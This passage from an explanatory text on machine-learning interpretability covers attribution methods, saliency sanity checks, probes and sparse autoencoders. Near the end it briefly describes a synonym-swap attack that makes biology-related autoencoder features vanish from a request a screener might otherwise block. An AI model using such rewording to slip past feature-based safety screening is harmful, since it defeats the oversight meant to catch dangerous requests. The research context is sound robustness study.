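2. It runs the network on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the real file.
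4. It fits a linear model with only a few variables to the weighted results and reports the coefficients.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where f is the network, g the linear model, x the real file, z a copy and D the distance between them. For text, the copies leave out words, and for pictures they grey out patches.

The user has to choose σ, which sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance. In the additive model's curve for arrears, the risk was 1.8 percent at zero months, then 4.4, 7.8, 23.6 and 25.4 percent at one to four months. For a household four months behind, a line through the last two points has a slope of 1.8 percentage points a month, while a line through all five has a slope of 6.6. Both slopes describe the model correctly over their own range, so the estimated effect of arrears on this household depends on σ.

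Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models, where they knew which words the model used, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words. They also applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist discussions with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, nearly all of them atheist. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 percent.

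### Shapley values

Suppose the average estimated risk is 3 percent. For one household, the expected estimate is 9 percent if only its arrears are known, 5 percent if only its job loss is known, and 15 percent if both are known. The household's other variables make no difference. Together, the two facts raise the estimate by 12 percentage points, but their separate effects of 6 and 2 points add up to only 8.

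Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the whole rise by averaging over the orders in which the facts could become known:

| Order | Points for arrears | Points for job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears first | 6 (from 3 to 9) | 6 (from 9 to 15) |
| Job loss first | 10 (from 5 to 15) | 2 (from 3 to 5) |
| Average | 8 | 4 |

For n variables, the score of variable i is

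φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other variables, and v(S) is the expected estimate when only the variables in S are known. With 20 variables, v must be calculated for 1,048,576 sets, so programs usually use a sample of them.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on this formula. It proves that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing variable scores zero, and a variable's score never falls when the model changes so that the variable contributes more. It also shows that LIME's linear fit produces Shapley values if the copies get particular weights.

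*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof gives a unique solution only after someone has chosen v, which requires deciding what it means for a variable to be "unknown".

### What "unknown" means

In the example, the program averaged over the unknown inputs. It could instead replace each one with the value from a reference household that has a job and no arrears. Suppose the network predicts a risk of 1 percent for the reference household, 3 percent with arrears alone, 2 percent with job loss alone and 15 percent with both. The scores are then 7.5 points for arrears and 6.5 for job loss. The network and the household are the same as before, but job loss now scores almost as high as arrears.

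The program can also average in two different ways. In the simplified files, all 200 North households were three months in arrears and no other household was. Suppose a model uses only arrears and gives a North household an estimate of 28.5 percent. If the program is given only the household's district, it can average the model's estimates over the households in that district. They are all in arrears, so the average is already 28.5 percent. Alternatively, the program can draw arrears from all the files regardless of district, which gives an average of 3 percent. The table shows how each choice divides the 25.5-point rise.

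| What the model uses | Average over matching households | Draw from all households |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears only | District 12.75, arrears 12.75 | District 0, arrears 25.5 |
| District only | District 12.75, arrears 12.75 | District 25.5, arrears 0 |

With matching households, the scores are identical for the sensible rule and the shortcut, so the office cannot use them to tell which one its network learned. Drawing from all households gives the two rules different scores, but the program then has to run the network on North households without arrears. The files contain no such households, and training did nothing to make the network's answers for them sensible.

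*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) is named after this choice. Someone checking a network for shortcuts needs scores that are true to the model. However, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the matching approach as standard, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists it as one of three common options.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in real data. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten variables, and the model used only three. The matching approach still gave nonzero scores to the other seven. An auditor checking whether a model uses sex, for example, could wrongly conclude that it does.

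Matching works less well when data are scarce. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of a household's values occurs anywhere else in the data, exact matching gives every variable the same score, whatever the model does. If the output rose by 12 points and there were 20 variables, each would get 0.6 points. Programs avoid this by accepting near matches or by estimating how the variables are related, but these methods give somewhat different scores.

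### Gradient maps

A gradient is the change in the output per unit of change in one input variable, for very small changes. Back-propagation computes gradients for a network's parameters during training, and it can also compute them for the inputs. If the input is a picture, a program can colour each pixel by its gradient to make a heat map called a saliency map.

Gradients can miss a variable that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

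f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0.

Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. The scores of all the variables always add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. Computing the scores takes only about 20 to 300 gradient calculations, far fewer calculations than exact Shapley values require for a picture.

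The user has to choose the baseline, which for pictures is often a black image. Any completely black pixel then scores zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This could matter on an X-ray if a dark area is the sign of disease.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 and 0, and the input is 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values give each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Others found counterexamples to their claim that integrated gradients are the only method with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplies corrected versions of the claim.

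### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The bank can find that figure by running the model on altered applications, without revealing how the model works, and the explanation may satisfy the EU's legal duty to explain.

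Ideally, the change is as small as possible, but someone has to decide what counts as small. A household that just missed the cutoff for help might have qualified with one more month of arrears or with $200 less income, and nothing in the network determines which change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving several counterfactuals, chosen partly for what the person can change.

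They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. The last aim makes sense for a loan but not for the city office, since telling a household that more arrears would have qualified it for help is bad advice. But the same statement can help a household contest the decision if a clerk mistyped its arrears, because the household learns that the error mattered.

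A counterfactual, like the curves of an additive model, describes the model, not causes in the world. If the model gives a lower estimate under another district code, that does not mean moving there would protect the family.

### Maps that ignore the network

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

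Plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without training.

As the researchers randomised the network's layers, the signs of the integrated gradients scores soon lost any relation to the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after many layers had been randomised. The scores are multiplied by the pixel values, so some of the picture remains visible whatever the network does.

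In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task affected these results. When it used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. The paper accepts that a map is useless for debugging if it does not depend on the model. Passing the test does not show that a map is accurate, however, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

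### When attributions can be no better than guessing

A variable can have a positive score even when increasing it would lower the output, although people often read a positive score as meaning that more of the variable would raise the output. Suppose arrears were the network's only variable, and its estimate peaked at 24 percent after three months, then fell to 20 percent at four months and 16 percent at five, perhaps because landlords who wait that long have usually agreed to a repayment plan. If the average estimate is 3 percent, a household four months behind gets a score of +17 points for arrears, but a fifth month would lower its estimate to 16 percent.

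Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this failure. It holds under four conditions:

- The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between this output and the average output for a set of baseline cases.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate curves, one per variable, each variable's score depends only on its own curve.
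- The possible models include functions made of straight pieces that can bend freely away from the case in question. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- The question is how the output responds when one variable changes within some range around the case, and the baseline includes values outside that range.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. For any rule that turns such scores into a yes-or-no answer, the theorem states that

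specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer when the truth is "yes", and specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the truth is "no". Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both and does as well as the best possible rule.

The proof starts with two models that behave in opposite ways near the household. Changing each model elsewhere shifts its average output without affecting its behaviour near the household. The right changes make the two models' scores equal, so nobody can use the scores to tell the models apart.

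This is a worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution methods to infer whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. On the five tabular datasets, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. On the three image datasets, every method was about as accurate as guessing.

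Their alternative is to run the model many times and examine its outputs. The office could try 50 values for each of the 20 variables in a household's file. These 1,000 runs of a tiny network would show directly where the estimate rises and falls. Combinations of variables need more runs, and so do pictures. They calculate that, for a patch of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply.

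### Conflicting and misleading explanations

Attribution methods define contribution in many different ways, so their explanations often conflict. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. A single method can also give inconsistent results. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that the random sampling LIME uses to create altered copies of an input adds uncertainty that users should not overlook, although Ribeiro and colleagues had considered LIME fairly robust to this randomness.

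*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different scoring methods agree more on how much each input contributed. This could make a network simpler and easier to explain, but agreement alone is weak evidence that the scores are faithful to the network, since two methods can share a flaw.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when input variables are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one trained copy of the network relies on the district and another on arrears, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about at least one of them.

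An organisation can exploit this freedom. It could choose the baseline that makes an awkward variable look unimportant, or tell a tenant about the counterfactual involving income and leave out the one involving the district, and every number it reported would still be correct. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately manipulate heat maps, according to the 2018 paper on sanity checks. Outsiders therefore have little protection if they see only the organisation's own explanations. They are better protected if an auditor can choose the method and test the model that makes the decisions.

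### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Developers may hope to use explanations to find shortcuts before they cause harm. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each case, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They confirmed that the networks trained on these images relied on the shortcut, and trained networks without the shortcut for comparison.

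The heat maps highlighted a tag when the researchers already knew about it and used images that contained it. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag for networks that did not use it. On images without the tag, they showed no clear sign of a problem. The maps did not reveal the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

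| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Smoothed gradient map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw gradient maps or concept scores became slightly more doubtful about the flawed model but did not reject it. Those who saw influential training images were equally lukewarm about both models. Only people who were warned and saw concept scores gave the flawed model a median rating below the midpoint.

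Ribeiro and colleagues got a much better result with a classifier they had deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

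This was an easier test because snow is visible, has an obvious name and covers much of the picture. Nearly half the students had thought of it without help. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures for longer without explanations. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts, so the negative result may not hold for every explanation. The safest reading is that explanations help most when a person can see the shortcut and recognise it as irrelevant.

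### Whether explanations improve decisions

Unlike a developer looking for a faulty model, a caseworker has to decide about one household at a time, and the evidence on whether explanations help with such decisions is inconsistent. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which Rong and colleagues found conflicting results across user studies for trust, understanding and the joint performance of people and AI. They attributed the conflicts mainly to differences in how researchers measured these outcomes. The review also describes an experiment with 60 participants in which meaningless explanations made it harder for people to judge how well a system performed.

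*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for some of the conflict. It reanalyses two controlled studies, measuring how much more accurate people were with explanations than without them. When people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative, explanations hardly helped, because they added little that people could not already see.

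For the city office, this suggests that an explanation might help if it points out a rent increase the caseworker tends to overlook, but highlighting arrears will not help a caseworker who always checks them first. The paper recommends a pilot in which people decide without explanations, so that designers can see what information those people are missing. The 4.7-point gain among radiologists who used heat maps is consistent with this account, since a small lesion is easy to overlook.

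Explanations do not always raise trust either. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on interface design for high-stakes decisions, participants rated the AI as more accurate after using a version with explanations, but the increase was not statistically significant. The results suggest that people may consider a system reliable if its suggestions are reasonably accurate, even when they do not understand how it works. Researchers therefore cannot judge the quality of an explanation by measuring trust alone. They also have to include cases where the AI is wrong and count how often people overrule it.

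### Questions the scores can answer

Attributions are useful for choosing what to test. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. If a model trained on that kind of data gives the ID a high score, the developer can alter the number, rerun the model and see whether the output changes. The researchers who studied COVID-19 X-rays did this when they swapped the letters that their heat maps had highlighted. Scores that reveal no shortcut are much less informative, because the method may have missed one.

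The scores also suit questions about dividing a total. An insurer might want to tell a customer how much each item on the form contributes to the gap between their premium and the standard rate. Complete methods give exactly this breakdown, provided the insurer states what standard it used. For a linear model with independent input variables, a variable's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its value minus the average, w(x − average). If each month of arrears adds 4 points and the average household is half a month behind, a household three months behind gets 10 points for arrears.

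In that linear model, the score also shows which way the estimate would move if the input changed, because a weight has the same sign whatever the input values are. The score does not show this in a network, where an input's effect can change direction. To tell a household what one more month of arrears would do, the office has to change that value and run the network again.

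## Finding the concepts a network represents

Scoring inputs works poorly for language models, because their inputs are tokens and one token can play many roles. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "Socrates" in an argument that Socrates is mortal because all humans are. If that token gets a high score, the model may have responded to the philosopher's name, to the subject of a premise or only to a capital letter. To find out which, researchers search the network's activations for features, which are properties the network represents.

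Features would be easy to find if each had its own unit, or neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but that this seems rare in language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### Three features in two neurons

Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature has a direction, which is a pattern of activations across the whole layer. When several features are present, their patterns add up.

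The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons. Suppose a language model that reads notes about tenants represents arrears, job loss and illness as directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of the two neurons' activations, which can be negative.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears | 1 | 0 |
| Job loss | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Illness | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Anyone who looked only at neuron 1 would see −0.5 for both job loss and illness. To read a feature back, the next layer can multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern and add the products. A feature that is present alone gives a reading of 1 for itself and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, for each of the others. These false readings are called interference. Here they are negative, so replacing negative numbers with zero removes them:

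| Features present | Arrears | Job loss | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrears and job loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are present, both readings are half what they should be. When all three are present, the patterns cancel and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore suits rare features. If each feature is present 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, then 95 percent of the notes that mention any of them mention only one. If each is present half the time, 43 percent do.

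In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the general version of this toy model is

x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where f lists the true strengths of the features, x the activations and f′ the readings. The columns of W are the directions, b is a set of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Elhage and colleagues trained such a model on five features of unequal importance with two neurons. When the features were usually present, the model kept the two most important. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a lone feature gives each neighbour a false reading of +0.31. The model can remove this by subtracting 0.31 from every reading, but the true feature then reads 0.69 instead of 1. *Feature Superposition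 in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which filtering out interference shrinks the real values.

A layer with n neurons has space for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Real layers can therefore fit many more of them than the toy models can. Elhage and colleagues still caution that it is very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks.

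### Probes

If researchers already know which concept they are looking for, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from a layer's activations. The city office could record the eight activations in the rent model's second hidden layer for every household and fit

ln[q/(1 − q)] = c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₈h₈

where q is the probability that the household lives in the North district, the h's are the activations, and c and the v's are the numbers to fit. If the probe works on held-out households, that layer contains information about the district.

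The probe's accuracy does not prove that the network uses this information, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. If only the fifth unit reflected the district and the output unit gave it a weight of zero, the probe would be accurate, but the district would not affect anyone's estimate through that layer. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent either, because the layer may hold it in a form that cannot be extracted with a linear formula.

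To train a probe, somebody also has to think of the concept and label examples of it. If only a handful of files mention a long hospital stay, a probe for long hospital stays has almost nothing to learn from.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for features that nobody has named in advance. It is a second network that takes the activations from one layer of the first and tries to rebuild them from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder and decoder are

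f = ReLU(W(a − b₁) + b₂)

â = b₁ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where a is the list of activations, â the rebuilt version, fᵢ the strength of feature i and dᵢ its direction. Training fits the encoder weights W, the constants b₁ and b₂, and the directions. The dictionary is much larger than the layer. For example, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined SAEs with 24,576 features for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that has 768 activations per token at each of the points they studied.

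In the standard version, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared difference is the reconstruction loss, and the rest is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active at once. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

The three-feature example shows how the penalty can lead an SAE to the right directions. To rebuild the pattern for illness, (−0.5, −0.87), an SAE with directions along the two neurons needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. An SAE with a direction for illness needs only a strength of 1. Both rebuild the pattern perfectly, so the second has the lower penalty overall.

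The same arithmetic can lead the SAE to merge two concepts that the model represents separately. When arrears and job loss occur together, using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Their combined pattern, (0.5, 0.87), also has length 1, so a single feature for "arrears and job loss" gives a penalty of only 1. If the two often occur together, the SAE may learn this merged feature instead.

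The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the SAE's estimate of that strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so when λ is 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Many newer SAEs avoid this by replacing the penalty with a rule. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features for each input and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets any feature below a learned threshold to zero.

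### How features get their labels

Training produces thousands of numbered features without names. To name one, a program collects passages in which the feature is strongly active and prompts a language model to describe what the passages have in common. Another model is then given only the proposed label and some new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active. The label's score depends on how often those predictions are right.

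This test can fail for rare features. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would include none of these about 90 percent of the time. The label "mentions of Socrates" would then get a perfect score, since it correctly predicts no activity anywhere. Testers can avoid this by including passages in which the feature is active, but if all of those passages mention Socrates, they will still miss the feature's response to Los Angeles.

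An average score over the whole dictionary can also hide problems in the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. In the typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features made up 7.8 percent of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30 percent.

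Heap and colleagues, whom Ladner and Althoff cite, found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights got label scores similar to those from trained models. A good score therefore does not show that the model learned the concept, because some features may only reflect patterns in the text that even a random network passes along.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network without showing how the network computed them. A transcoder imitates that computation. In the rent model, an SAE on the second hidden layer would take that layer's eight activations and be trained to reproduce them. A transcoder would take the first layer's 16 activations and be trained to produce the second layer's eight, using its own dictionary of features.

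In a language model, the usual target is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, the part of each block that processes one token at a time. The transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but its reconstruction loss compares its output with the MLP's output:

‖MLP(a) − T(a)‖²

The transcoder T replaces a step of the computation, so researchers can follow its weights from the input to a feature and on to the output. This makes transcoders useful for attribution graphs. Its task is also harder than rebuilding an input. Ladner and Althoff call both kinds a "replacement network", because in both cases people read a substitute's features and assume they describe the original.

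### Whether the features are really there

The evidence for this assumption is mixed, partly because researchers mean different things by success. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and separates four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a sparse autoencoder recovers the features a model has, that its labels are informative, that the model uses those features in its computation, and that they help with a practical task.

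Researchers can directly check whether a method recovers the true features only on artificial data, where they chose those features. In one experiment with 128 features, a TopK sparse autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of them when it kept 20 features per input, but only 23.4 percent when it kept 50. Nobody knows how many it should keep for a real language model.

SAEs can also divide concepts awkwardly. In feature splitting, several features share one concept. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, an SAE might have a feature for words starting with L that stays inactive on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature already covers the first letter. Someone who saw the inactive feature could wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the L.

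In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trace some splitting to concepts that do not fit on a single direction. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the months form a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. If activations could fall anywhere on such a ring, an SAE limited to one feature at a time would need 32 directions to keep the error below 10 percent of the ring's radius, and 315 to keep it below 1 percent. An SAE that could use two features at once could reconstruct the activations perfectly with three directions 120 degrees apart, but they show that the standard penalty can still favour adding more. They identified 77 SAE features that responded to month names, compared with 8 groups in their own design, which gives each concept several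 dimensions. Their design reduced absorption but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

If an SAE found the model's own features, training it again from a different random start should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of them. SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 percent, and across nine training runs, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one run.

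Some unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, well above the average of 0.72. A single SAE therefore probably misses features that people would find interesting. Smaller dictionaries, longer training and the older ReLU design with a sparsity penalty each increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that people should not treat it as a complete list of the features a model uses.

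More recent work makes the instability look less damaging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. As a group, though, the unstable features kept appearing in the same regions of activation space. The ring of months suggests how this can happen. Two SAEs could place their directions at different angles around the same ring, so that few individual features match although both SAEs have found the ring.

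### SAEs against simpler methods

The measured benefit of SAE features on practical tasks depends heavily on what they are compared with. In some studies of Google's Gemma models, classifiers built on SAE features did better than classifiers built on the model's activations at the last token. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) added ordinary probes that could use every token in a passage. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this reduced the apparent advantage of SAE probes that also combined information across tokens. The earlier gains may therefore have come partly from a weak baseline, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

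SAEs also did worse than a simpler method at making a model answer in a chosen language. The simpler method takes the average activations for text in that language, subtracts the average for other text, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes. It scored 84.5 on a measure that combined using the right language with giving a relevant answer, while the same calculation with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods were applied at different layers because SAEs were available for only some of them, which may explain part of the gap.

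Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. The case for an SAE is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. The COVID-19 researchers could have used a probe to test whether their networks represented the style of the letters on an X-ray, but only after somebody suspected the letters. An SAE might have found that style without anyone suspecting it first, provided its dictionary included a feature for it and somebody recognised that feature.

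### Synonyms and paraphrases

Most evaluations measure how well a replacement network rebuilds activations on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff tested whether the network's features stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. They chose a word in each sentence and altered the text before it at three levels: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 strongest features at the chosen word before and after the change.

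Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. If two lists of 20 features share ten, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows the average over all layers. Replacing all the content words gave results in between.

| Model | SAE, one synonym | SAE, rephrased | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
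| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | Not tested | Not tested |

The numbers in the table are worst cases, and ordinary paraphrases probably change the features less. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations for all its altered versions and took the lowest and highest value of each activation. These limits define a box, and a program searched the box for the point with the least overlap. If two paraphrases gave activations of (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also include (0, 1), which perhaps no sentence produces.

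The paper's most striking example has the same limitation. In a request about how someone could "culture a sample", four of the eight strongest SAE features in Gemma 2 2B were related to biology, so a person screening requests by these features might have blocked it. After an attack based on swaps such as "somebody" for "someone", all four dropped out of the top eight. But the program found that result by searching the box for a point that suppressed those four features, and the paper does not show that the swap alone had the same effect.

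The researchers also measured the gap between each replacement network and the model, defined as the largest error in any single activation anywhere in the box. A search can show that the gap is at least a certain size. To prove an upper limit, they used a verifier, a program that calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if an activation lies between 2 and 3 and its weight is −2, the product must lie between −6 and −4. Carrying such ranges through the calculation gives a limit that the error cannot exceed anywhere in the box, but this limit may be much too high because the ranges allow combinations of values that cannot occur.

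For the SAE on GPT-2's layer 1, the certified limit was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording caused in the model itself. The gap grew in later layers in all five models. In GPT-2, the errors found by searching also grew, so loose calculations cannot fully explain the growing gap.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6 with an extra loss term that penalised the range of possible errors. The certified limit fell by about 90 percent, and the number of features the SAE used on an unaltered input fell from 74 to 14. The median limit was still about 50, although the box typically extended no more than 0.7 from its centre in any activation. In a separate test with a box that extended only 0.01, retraining raised the median limit from 11 to 30. Retraining seems to make the SAE less accurate close to the original sentence but more accurate further away.

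After retraining, the verifier could guarantee that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21 percent of the one-synonym edits, so the SAE may not be the cause. When the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement network should show different features. Repeating the overlap test only on edits that left the prediction unchanged would help separate changes in the model from faults in the SAE. All five models are small by current standards, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, so the size of the problem in leading models is unknown.

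### What a feature label justifies

Suppose the city office has a language model read caseworkers' notes, and an SAE shows that a feature labelled "dispute with the landlord" is active on a note about one family. The label is a guess if it rests only on the few passages where the feature was strongest. If it also predicts which new passages activate the feature, the office can conclude that this note resembles others that activate it, which is a good reason for a caseworker to read the note.

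Someone has to test the feature on near misses before concluding that it responds specifically to disputes. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe research suggesting that features associated with a language may respond to its writing system rather than the language itself. A tester could check a feature labelled "Russian" on Russian written in Latin letters and on Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic. The office could try notes in which landlord and tenant settle a repair amicably, and notes that describe a dispute without using the word "dispute".

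An inactive feature justifies much less than an active one. The dispute may have activated a more specific feature, such as one for broken heating, or the dictionary may have no feature for it. So the office should not take a family off its list just because the label did not appear.

Even a well-tested label only describes when a feature is active, and the model may not use information about the dispute when it estimates the family's risk. Testing whether it does requires changing the feature's strength inside the model and checking whether the estimate changes.

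## Tracing how a network computes its answer

*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) compares an active feature that the model does not use to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a feature carries with an intervention, which changes an activation while the rest of the network runs as usual. If switching off the feature for a dispute with the landlord lowers a family's estimated risk from 20 to 12 percent, the model was probably using that information. Deleting the dispute from the notes would be a worse test, because the same sentences may also mention arrears or illness.

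### Patching one pair of sentences

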